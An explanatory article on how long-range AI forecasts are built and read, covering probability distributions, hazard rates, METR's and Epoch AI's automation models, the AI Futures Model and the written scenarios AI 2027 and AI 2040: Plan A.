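# How long-range AI forecasts are built and what their empty years mean

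## What does a long-range AI forecast say, and how is it read?

A long-range AI forecast is a claim, reaching ten years or more into the future, about what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do or when. Research groups, government offices, survey teams and individual forecasters publish them. In most, the forecaster tries to date milestones, which are defined capabilities or events such as the full automation of coding, or an AI that equals the top human experts at nearly every mental task. The dates range from next year to well into the next century.

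Many long-range AI forecasts place most of their events in the early years. A forecast that reaches 2060, for example, may include dozens of events before 2030 and almost none after 2040. An empty period is a stretch of years within the forecast's range that has few or no events. The forecaster may or may not be making a claim about those years. That depends largely on the kind of forecast, because three quite different products are called forecasts.

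### Distributions, curves and scenarios

One kind of long-range forecast is a probability distribution over the date of a single milestone. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points among the coming years, usually reserving some for the possibility that the milestone never comes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built an interactive model that does this. It uses assumptions about investment, hardware prices, better algorithms and the computation required to calculate the probability that developers train a "transformative" AI in each year. A reader can look up the probability for 2045, but it covers only that milestone. A forty-year chart of the forecast can show at most one event, so most of its years will be blank whatever else the forecaster expects to happen.

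A simulated curve tracks a quantity over time instead of predicting a date. The modeller writes equations for AI progress, draws the uncertain parameters at random, computes one possible future (a simulation run), and repeats. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a small model of this kind in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its charts show the share of AI research and development that AI systems can do themselves in 40 runs, most of which reach 99% by the early to middle 2030s. Each run has a value for every year until it stops. The curves don't show anything else, such as what the automated researchers discover or how governments respond. METR stopped the runs at 99.9999% automation to keep the arithmetic stable, not because it predicted that progress would end there.

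The remaining product is a written scenario, a dated and internally consistent account of how events might unfold. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, in which an AI company automates its own research within a few years. A scenario can give far more detail about a given year than a distribution can, including who acts, in what order and why, but it usually lacks a probability. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five narratives, which contrast on purpose and so cannot all come true. A scenario also need not be a forecast. In *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments hold it back; otherwise it would have arrived in 2030. The group calls the piece "a recommendation, not a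 prediction", so 2040 is not its expected date for superintelligence.

### One milestone in numbers

Most of the vocabulary describes probability distributions and is easiest to explain with an invented example. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster estimates when an AI system will first be able to run a national railway with no human staff. She gives a 5% probability to 2027, 10% to 2028, 15% to 2029, and 10% each to 2030 and 2031. She gives 2% to each year from 2032 to 2041 and 1% to each year from 2042 to 2061. The remaining 10% is for later or never.

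| Year | Yearly probability | Cumulative probability at year's end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% | 18% |
| 2030 | 10% | 40% | 14% |
| 2031 | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 2032 | 2% | 52% | 4% |
| 2041 | 2% | 70% | 6% |
| 2042 | 1% | 71% | 3% |
| 2061 | 1% | 90% | 9% |

The yearly probability is the chance, seen from today, that the milestone falls in a particular year. The cumulative probability is the chance that it has arrived by the end of a given year, found by adding the yearly probabilities up to and including that year. The mode is the single most likely year, here 2029, although the forecaster thinks the milestone probably won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median is the date by which she gives it an even chance of having arrived, here the end of 2031. Her 80% interval runs from the middle of 2028, by which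 she gives it a 10% chance, to the end of 2061, by which she gives it a 90% chance. The median is three and a half years after the start of this interval and thirty years before its end, though each side holds 40% of the probability.

The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If p(t) is the probability for year t and F(t) is the cumulative probability through that year, the hazard rate is p(t) / (1 − F(t−1)). Seen from 2026, the railway milestone has a 1% chance of happening in 2061 and an 11% chance of not happening before then. The hazard rate for 2061 is therefore 1/11, or about 9%. Someone in January 2061 would give the milestone this chance of happening that year if it had not happened yet and they had learned nothing else since 2026.

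The same table can be drawn as yearly bars or as a cumulative line, and the later years look very different in each. The bars peak around 2029, and from 2042 they are one fifteenth as tall as the peak, so a reader could easily take them for zero. The cumulative line climbs steeply to 50% and then more slowly, with 20 percentage points of the rise falling between 2042 and 2061.

Real distributions are lopsided in the same way. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines one that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave for the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35%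 for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for all later terms. He doubts that any single number can convey this spread. He writes that academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people take it as the date from which they may complain that nothing has happened.

Such numbers also go out of date quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post that Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance of that kind of AI before 2028.

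The wording of a milestone can matter as much as the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound similar, but their dates are 69 years apart, and a reader who missed the difference in wording could mistake the gap for a disagreement about how fast AI is moving.

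### What the curves measure

Effective compute is one of two quantities that often appear on the axes of simulated curves. It is the computation developers use to train a system, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new training run uses ten times the computation of an old one, and better algorithms now reach the old performance with a fifth of the computation, effective compute has grown fiftyfold. Epoch AI also describes it as the raw computation a developer would have needed to reach a given performance if algorithms had not improved.

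In this definition, "the same performance" means nothing until someone picks a measure of performance, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026. The group added that it was becoming harder to defend treating training computation as a single number that determines a system's capability. Its website now shows a combined benchmark score by default.

The other quantity is the task time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), written when leading models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR hires professionals to do software tasks, times them, and has the AI system attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the system's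 chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

People misread the result in several ways. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) also warns that people can't hand over all tasks shorter than a system's horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

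METR's measurements have had trouble keeping up with AI models, and by May 2026 it regarded those above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. It published a new round of measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

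Forecast distance is the number of years between when a forecast is made and the date it concerns. Forecasters also call this a "horizon", but it is separate from the task time horizon. For example, a 2026 prediction that AI systems will manage month-long tasks by 2029 has a task time horizon of one month and a forecast distance of three years.

### Conditions, and the share left for later or never

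Many published probabilities are conditional forecasts, which apply only if some assumption holds, and people tend to leave out the assumption when they repeat the number. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that its members had not agreed on one. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. The group decided to forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the same post calls for a pause, which would break that assumption.

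The condition attached to a forecast can change its probability a great deal. Suppose the railway forecaster's 40% by the end of 2030 assumes no government intervention. She gives intervention an even chance, and would lower her forecast to 10% if it happened. Her unconditional probability is then half of 40% plus half of 10%, or 25%. A reader who has only the 40% cannot calculate the 25% without knowing how likely she thinks intervention is and what her forecast would be if it happened.

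Readers also tend to overlook the probability beyond the end of the chart. In the railway example, the cumulative line stops at 90% in 2061. The remaining 10% covers both a milestone that arrives in 2075 and one that never arrives, and readers can't tell from the chart how it is split between them. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost everything) would still not exist in 2050. His colleague Eli Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085, which put a tenth of his probability more than 50 years after his median.

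Lifland's figures were an all-things-considered forecast, meaning the distribution a forecaster reaches after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. The model alone gave a 90th percentile of 2062, and Lifland used his judgment to move it 23 years later, to 2085. The far end of a distribution can therefore depend as much on the forecaster's distrust of the model as on the model itself.

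### Three readings of an empty period

Suppose a chart shows many milestones before 2032 and almost none from 2042 on. One reading is that the forecaster expects a milestone but can't date it, and has spread its probability so thinly over the later decades that no single year stands out. On this reading, the empty years reflect limited evidence about timing, and the milestone may well occur in one of them.

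Another reason a forecast may have empty years is that the forecaster expects change to slow, perhaps because the things that drive AI progress will stop growing so fast. METR's small model includes the assumption that the computation available to developers will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that the yearly growth factor will then fall from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. If a forecast shows little happening in 2050 because of an expected slowdown, that is a real prediction about 2050, which observers could eventually check.

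The blank may also come from a missing mechanism, a process that could produce events in reality but is not in the model. METR's model leaves out the possibility that AI changes the wider economy and the economy in turn speeds up AI. Epoch AI built a different model, GATE, around a feedback loop of investment and automation. If such a loop matters in the 2040s, it is missing from a chart of those years because the modeller did not include it, and the forecaster may have no view about those years at all.

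One forecast can contain more than one of these. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the range, an author at the AI Futures Project replied that the range might widen if progress was disappointing, with uncertainty "smeared out over more years in the right tail". He attributed this to the structure of the distribution and to slower growth in computation and human labour further out. The first is uncertainty about dates and the second is an expected slowdown, and both lower the same part of the curve.

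## How do quantitative models project AI progress over decades?

A quantitative model uses assumptions about the inputs to AI research to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. The modeller starts with the computing power ("compute") and human labour available in each future year. A growth law specifies how much these inputs improve software efficiency. Multiplying that efficiency by compute gives effective compute. The modeller also needs a rule for how much work AI can do at each level of effective compute, and a threshold that counts as the milestone. Nearly every number is uncertain, so the modeller runs the simulation many times, and the forecast consists of the dates at which the runs cross the threshold.

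### A model without feedback

The interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023 has most of these steps in a simple form. For each future year it multiplies I, the dollars a developer would spend on the largest training run, by F, the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys, and by A, the efficiency of algorithms compared with the starting year. Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives when

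A × I × F > T

where T is the effective compute needed to train such a system. Epoch AI based T on a test of writing. It estimated how much training a system would need before a judge had to read something as long as a scientific paper to tell its work from a human expert's.

Spending and algorithmic efficiency can't grow forever, so the model caps both. It replaces v, the value the trend alone would give, with l(1 − e^(−v/l)), where l is the limit. The cap has little effect while v is far below the limit. The formula gives 63% of the limit when v equals l, and 95% when v is three times l.

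Each run draws its own growth rates, limits and value of T. The probability that transformative AI arrives by a given year is the share of runs in which A × I × F has passed T by then. With Epoch AI's default settings, this was 57% for 2030, 85% for 2050 and 91% for 2100. A tenth of the runs had passed T by 2025 (the 10th percentile), half by 2029 (the median) and nine tenths by 2084 (the 90th percentile). The 9% that had not passed T by 2100 are counted as "later or never".

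Events in a run don't change its inputs, so algorithms improve on the same schedule whether AI systems do none of the research or most of it. Epoch AI cautioned that extrapolative models like this can overstate the chance of especially long timelines, and that modeling the processes behind the trends may give narrower ranges.

### METR's two equations

METR's model, which Thomas Kwa built and wrote up in about 15 hours in February 2026, includes the missing feedback. As AI automates more of AI research, software improves faster, which lets AI automate still more. The whole model is two equations:

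S′(t) = (L(t) / (1 − f(t)))^α × C(t)^ζ × S(t)^(1−β)

f(t) = σ( v × [log(C(t) × S(t)) − log E_hac] )

In the upper equation, S is software efficiency and S′ is the rate at which it rises. L is the human labour in AI research, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The equation divides L by 1 − f because humans work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do three quarters of the tasks, all the staff work on the remaining quarter, and each of those tasks gets four times as many people. Kwa assumes that the automated tasks never delay the others.

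Research production, R, is the product of a labour term and a compute term, a form economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents α and ζ set how much R rises with extra labour and compute. With α at 0.2, quadrupling the people per task raises R by only 32%, since 4^0.2 is 1.32.

The last term, S^(1−β), represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S′/S = R × S^(−β). If β is 0.6, the same research effort produces only a quarter of the original growth rate once software is ten times as efficient. Modellers took this law from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones.

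The lower equation turns effective compute, C × S, into the share of tasks automated. E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and v sets its steepness: effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to take automation from 50% to 73%. The equation is easier to use in another form:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E_hac)^v

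The ratio of automated to unautomated work therefore rises as a power of effective compute. The automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so METR sets its milestone at 99%.

The model's eight parameters come from these assumptions:

| Quantity | METR's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
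| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α / (α + ζ), labour's share of the exponents | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β, how quickly ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls in a straight line from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa describes these as basically educated guesses, based on other models and asking around. The starting share, f, also determines E_hac. AI multiplies the work of human researchers by 1 / (1 − f), so a starting share of 25% implies that AI already multiplies their work by 1.33, and a share of 50% implies that it doubles it. For each quantity with a range, the program draws a value from a triangular distribution, which makes values near the ends of the range rare.

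### One run by hand

In this example, one run draws a starting share of 37.5%, 1/v = 3, α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7 and β = 0.6. Labour, compute and software efficiency all equal 1 in January 2026. The example keeps the growth rate of software constant within each year to shorten the arithmetic, whereas a computer would take much smaller steps.

At the start, 37.5% of tasks are automated and 62.5% are not, a ratio of 0.6. During 2026 software efficiency grows fivefold and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. Since the exponent v is one third, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks is multiplied by the cube root of 13, about 2.35. This raises the ratio to 1.41 and the automated share to 1.41 / 2.41, or 58.5%.

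Three changes affect the growth rate of software in 2027. The staff has doubled, and the work left for it has shrunk from 62.5% to 41.5% of the total, so each remaining task has three times as many people. This multiplies the growth rate by 3^0.2, or 1.25. The extra compute multiplies it by 2.6^0.7, or 1.95. Ideas have also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 5^(−0.6), or 0.38. The combined multiplier is 0.93, so software grows by a factor of 5^0.93, or about 4.4, in 2027. By the end of the year, AI can do 76% of the research.

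Repeating the step gives the rest of the run. Here 2029 is the last year of fast growth in labour and compute.

| January | Compute | Software efficiency | Effective compute | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 2027 | 2.6 | 5 | 13 | 58.5% |
| 2028 | 6.8 | 22 | 150 | 76% |
| 2029 | 18 | 102 | 1,800 | 88% |
| 2030 | 46 | 490 | 22,500 | 94.4% |
| 2031 | 91 | 2,440 | 223,000 | 97.3% |
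| 2032 | 180 | 7,900 | 1.4 million | 98.5% |
| 2033 | 350 | 23,100 | 8.1 million | 99.2% |

This run passes 99% automation in the second half of 2032. Until 2030, the added labour and compute almost offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and software efficiency grows four- to fivefold a year. Once labour and compute grow more slowly, that rate falls to about threefold. Near the top of this run's curve, halving the work left for humans also takes eight times the effective compute.

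Across METR's runs, the median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of observations. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date because he hadn't thought much about the parameter values. He would have liked to test the model on earlier years, but AI automated so little of AI research before 2025 that there is almost nothing to test it on.

Several of Kwa's assumptions deliberately push the date later, including the rule that AI never automates everything. The Cobb-Douglas function pushes it earlier, because it lets enough compute make up for any shortage of people. A commenter on the forum copy of METR's note replaced it with a function in which a shortage of either input holds research back, and the date moved by perhaps two years. The same commenter then switched off software progress and still got 99% automation by 2045, because growth in compute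 was enough given the assumed automation curve. Kwa agreed that the curve's shape is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

### The AI Futures Model's three stages

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters by METR's count. It uses the same kind of law for software efficiency as METR's model. But instead of treating AI research as a single pool of tasks, as METR's model does, it separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. Compute for experiments is limited, so taste matters more as coding gets easier.

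In its first stage, the model estimates when the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, will arrive. In the December 2025 version, the forecasters extended METR's trend in task time horizons and guessed how long a horizon such an AI would need. They also allowed for slower growth in compute or staff, which would flatten the trend, and for AI's own help with research, which would steepen it.

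They also thought that each doubling of the horizon might take less time than the one before. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. A trend can reach that in finite time if its doubling times shrink fast enough, but not if they stay constant. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

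The curve for coding automation differs from METR's for a similar reason. It levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite amount of effective compute, which makes a complete Automated Coder possible. Kwa called the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary", and it looks more like a way to let the curve reach 100% than an estimate.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to an AI whose research taste matches that of the top human researcher, at which point the company no longer needs human researchers. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. Automated coding alone has a limited effect, because adding coders who work in parallel helps less than making each coder faster. In the model, a hundred times as many coders finish the work only about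 ten times as fast.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Superintelligence arrives along the way, when AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Whether progress accelerates on the way there depends largely on a race between taste and difficulty. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when software efficiency doubles once, and let β be, as in METR's equation, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If nothing but taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes

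2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Eli Lifland's median values were β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, which give 2^0.27, or about 1.2. Each doubling then takes 20% longer than the last, and the loop slows down by itself. If m is larger than β, each doubling is faster than the last. That happened in 38% of the simulation runs. Runs where it did not happen could still reach superintelligence, because compute keeps growing in the meantime.

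These later stages have the least evidence behind them. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on how fast progress would be after automation than on when automation would happen, and the group described its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures Project expects a trend to last about as long as it has already lasted, and it would not confidently extend the horizon trend for thirty years. It runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but accepts that they become more likely to diverge from reality the further they go.

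### Three ways to date the coding milestone

A weak point of the December version was the time horizon it treated as full coding automation. The median guess was about 125 years of human work, according to the forum discussion of METR's note, and nobody can time a person on a task that long. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that there might be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. It kept the time horizon as one way to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder and added two others, coding uplift and revenue.

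Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters track uplift minus one and assume it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

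In the full model, the forecasters enter today's uplift and its current doubling time, then fit the coding part of the model to those two numbers to find the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. The doubling time shortens as full automation approaches.

Uplift has the advantage that people have a better idea of what value would count as full automation, but today's value is harder to measure. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project thought Anthropic's staff were probably overestimating. Kokotajlo's value of 2 is a compromise between these two sources.

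Revenue is a less direct measure. The forecasters fit a curve between the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, and the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They guess how much a company would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder, then use the curve to find the matching score. The model assumes the score is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so they can calculate the effective compute required from the score. The curve leaves out profit margins and how much compute a company devotes to serving customers, which also affect revenue. To allow for this, the forecasters choose slower revenue growth than the recent trend.

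Each forecaster runs the model separately with each of these anchors, then takes a weighted average of the resulting probability distributions, with the most weight on uplift. Suppose a forecaster gives uplift a weight of 50%, time horizon 30% and revenue 20%, and the three runs give a 70%, 60% and 40% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2030. The combined forecast is 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40, or 61%. If dates in the 2050s appeared only in the revenue run, an average of the three medians would lose them, but averaging the distributions keeps them at a fifth of their original probability.

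The three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. It is probably not a strong reason, because the same people guessed the parameters for all three anchors and used the same projections of compute and labour. If compute grew more slowly than expected, all three dates would be too early. The group acknowledged that it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, although it mostly avoided looking at results while choosing the parameters.

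The August version also simulates the training of each leading model. A better algorithm is of little use until a developer has trained a system with it, and including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The forecasts keep changing. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August changes made the group's timelines slightly shorter again. The group plans to keep updating them regularly as new evidence comes in.

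### GATE and the wider economy

In METR's model and the AI Futures Model, compute follows a preset schedule, regardless of how much work AI automates. Leaving out automation's effect on compute may not matter much over a few years, since chip factories take time to build, but it is a large omission over decades.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, instead calculates the amount of compute in each year. Investment in AI buys effective compute, which automates work throughout the economy. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

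The laws for better technology resemble METR's, but their input is money. Software efficiency grows at the rate

S′/S = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

where θ sets how productive the spending is, φ how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra spending helps. Hardware follows an equation of the same form. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new chips. Chips also lose about 30% of their value to the economy each year through failure and obsolescence, and adding them quickly is expensive. Epoch AI considers cost curves in which the expense of expansion rises faster than the square of its speed.

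GATE sets a ceiling on efficiency, and the growth rate falls in proportion to how many factors of ten are left before reaching it. Suppose software could become at most 10,000 times as efficient as at the start, and has improved 100-fold so far. Two of the four factors of ten remain, so efficiency grows at half the rate it would without a ceiling. GATE also includes a limit on heat, which makes usable compute level off at 2 × 10^38 operations a year. Epoch AI derived this figure from the most efficient conventional chips that physics allows, running on 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

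GATE models automation as a straight line instead of METR's S-curve. Automation stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches a starting point, then rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute until AI can do every task, which it never can in METR's model. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at first, automation starts to rise at 10^32 operations, and full automation needs 10^36. At 10^34, halfway in factors of ten, AI can do the original 10% plus half of the remaining 90%, or 55% in total.

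In the model, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the present value of all future consumption. The basic version assumes the planner knows in advance how well AI will work, which real investors don't. Epoch AI expects that including investors' doubts, as an optional part of the model does, would moderate investment and slow automation. The basic version is therefore closer to a picture of what an economy could do if it were sure of the outcome than to a forecast of what investors will do.

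Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, thought GATE was better than earlier models at representing how automation makes money that pays for more chip factories. GATE leaves out other things that could matter over the same decades. Its list of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of work appear, and it includes no productivity growth from research outside AI. Like METR's model, it also leaves out the supply of training data.

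### Where these models came from

The current models descend from attempts to calculate how much compute a human-level AI would need. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated this by asking what it would take to train something like a human brain. Her "biological anchors" report projected growth in effective compute and gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, kept Cotra's approach and added the effect of AI on AI research. His best guess was that going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, and the median time for this in his model was only three years. The essay *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains the report's reasoning, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff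 Speeds* lets readers run the model with their own assumptions. GATE's gap between the start and completion of automation comes from Davidson, and its size is just as uncertain.

With Davidson's original settings, his model gave 2040 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

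Since Cotra's and Davidson's models, the main change has been in the evidence for how much compute is enough. Cotra and Davidson had little data on AI doing research, so they used the brain as a reference point. The AI Futures Project replaced that reference point with time horizons, then gave most of the weight to coding uplift. METR's model starts from the share of AI research that AI can already do. GATE still requires an explicit figure for the compute needed to automate everything, which users can change.

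## How are dated written scenarios built?

A written scenario includes the people and governments that simulation models leave out. Its author writes one period, asks what the people in the story would do next, and then writes the following period. Models and trends help with the dates, but most of the content comes from the author's judgment.

### One period at a time

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, without aiming for a particular ending. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and wrote the whole scenario again. After finishing the first ending, they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises, which took several more drafts. The two endings are called "race" and "slowdown", after the choice that separates them.

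The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. To work out how such rivals might behave, the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are war games in which people play governments or companies and decide how to react as a crisis develops. More than 100 people also gave feedback.

For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI in the story does enough of the research to push progress above those trends, and the team considered everything after that point much less predictable.

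The key date is March 2027, when OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, only faster and more cheaply. This date came partly from METR's task time horizons, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling time kept shrinking, by March 2027 AI systems would be able to do software tasks that take a skilled human years, with 80% reliability. The team combined this trend with estimates of how far METR's tasks fall short of real work.

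For each later milestone, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, and then how much AI would speed them up. If people would need four years and AI makes their research ten times as fast, the step takes about five months. In the race ending, OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, a vastly better one in November and superintelligence in December.

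The result is one path through a very wide range of possibilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their best guess at what superhuman AI might look like, but also "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, three years after the date in the scenario he co-wrote.

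The speed of events within 2027 is a separate guess. In the team's rough median estimate, AI would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything within that year, but they thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the events of 2027 would be spread over five years, to the end of 2031, and a chart of them would look much emptier.

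### Why the 2021 scenario stopped at 2026

Kokotajlo had tried this once before. In August 2021 he published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". He had meant to continue it to AGI and beyond but stopped at 2026 because, as he explained when he introduced *AI 2027*, he had "chickened out".

Kokotajlo also faced a practical obstacle. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of scenario co-writer Scott Alexander, Kokotajlo's 2021 post promised a sequel about 2027 and later. OpenAI hired him a year afterwards, he was limited in how far he could speculate in public while he worked there, and the sequel never appeared.

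The 2021 scenario ends at 2026. Its author had planned to write about the arrival of AGI, but he left the later years blank because he didn't want to publish his guesses about them.

### A recommendation with dates

The AI Futures Project again developed its scenario step by step in *AI 2040: Plan A*, this time to recommend a course of action. The PDF is 90 pages long and goes year by year from 2027 to 2040, according to Timewell, a consultancy that summarised the scenario after its release in July 2026.

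Alexander, who wrote a smaller part of this scenario, explains its rules in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The American government makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would, including trying to thwart America when they have reason to. In the late 2020s, the two governments agree to track down AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. In the early 2030s, they let AI companies train more capable systems, under a limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s, they pause development once AIs are about as capable as the top human geniuses, and use them to work on making superintelligence safe.

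The timetable in Plan A depends on how long governments could hold AI back under such a deal, whereas the dates in *AI 2027* depend on how fast the technology might advance. Arms-control treaties tend to break down, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project also expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and assumes that China would use its hidden chips for a secret military project. By its calculations, that project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. All three considerations suggest that the slowdown has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

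The last date has even less support. AIs start an intelligence explosion in 2040, soon after governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten describes this timing as "just for narrative flow". Alexander, one of the contributors, would give the AIs until 2100 if they thought they needed that long to be sure it was safe. A chart that listed "superintelligence, 2040" would therefore make the date look firmer than he thinks it is.

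Plan A also comes with shorter sketches of other policies, including a race at full speed and an indefinite halt. The later years of these sketches are thin because less work went into them. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said that he had gone into less detail on them and had "trailed off, ending ambiguously".

### How many chapters each year gets

| Scenario | Period | Dated chapters | Typical step |
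|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Mid-2025 to the end of 2025 | 2 | About 4 months |
| *AI 2027* | 2026 | 3 | 4 months |
| *AI 2027* | January to September 2027 | 9 | 1 month |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | 2027 to 2040 | Year by year | 12 months |

The chapters of *AI 2027* cover shorter periods as the scenario moves further from the present. The team described 2027 month by month because they expected the most to happen then, even though they considered it much harder to predict than 2026.

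The later chapters cover more research progress, though they span fewer months. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, so a four-month chapter covers progress that would otherwise take six months. By September 2027 they improve 50 times as fast, so a one-month chapter covers progress that would otherwise take about four years.

The gap between dated headings lengthens to a year in Plan A, where governments are holding the technology back, but much still changes within each gap. In 2033 every American gets a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year, paid for by AI-driven growth, and by 2035 it has grown 64-fold to $1.6 million.

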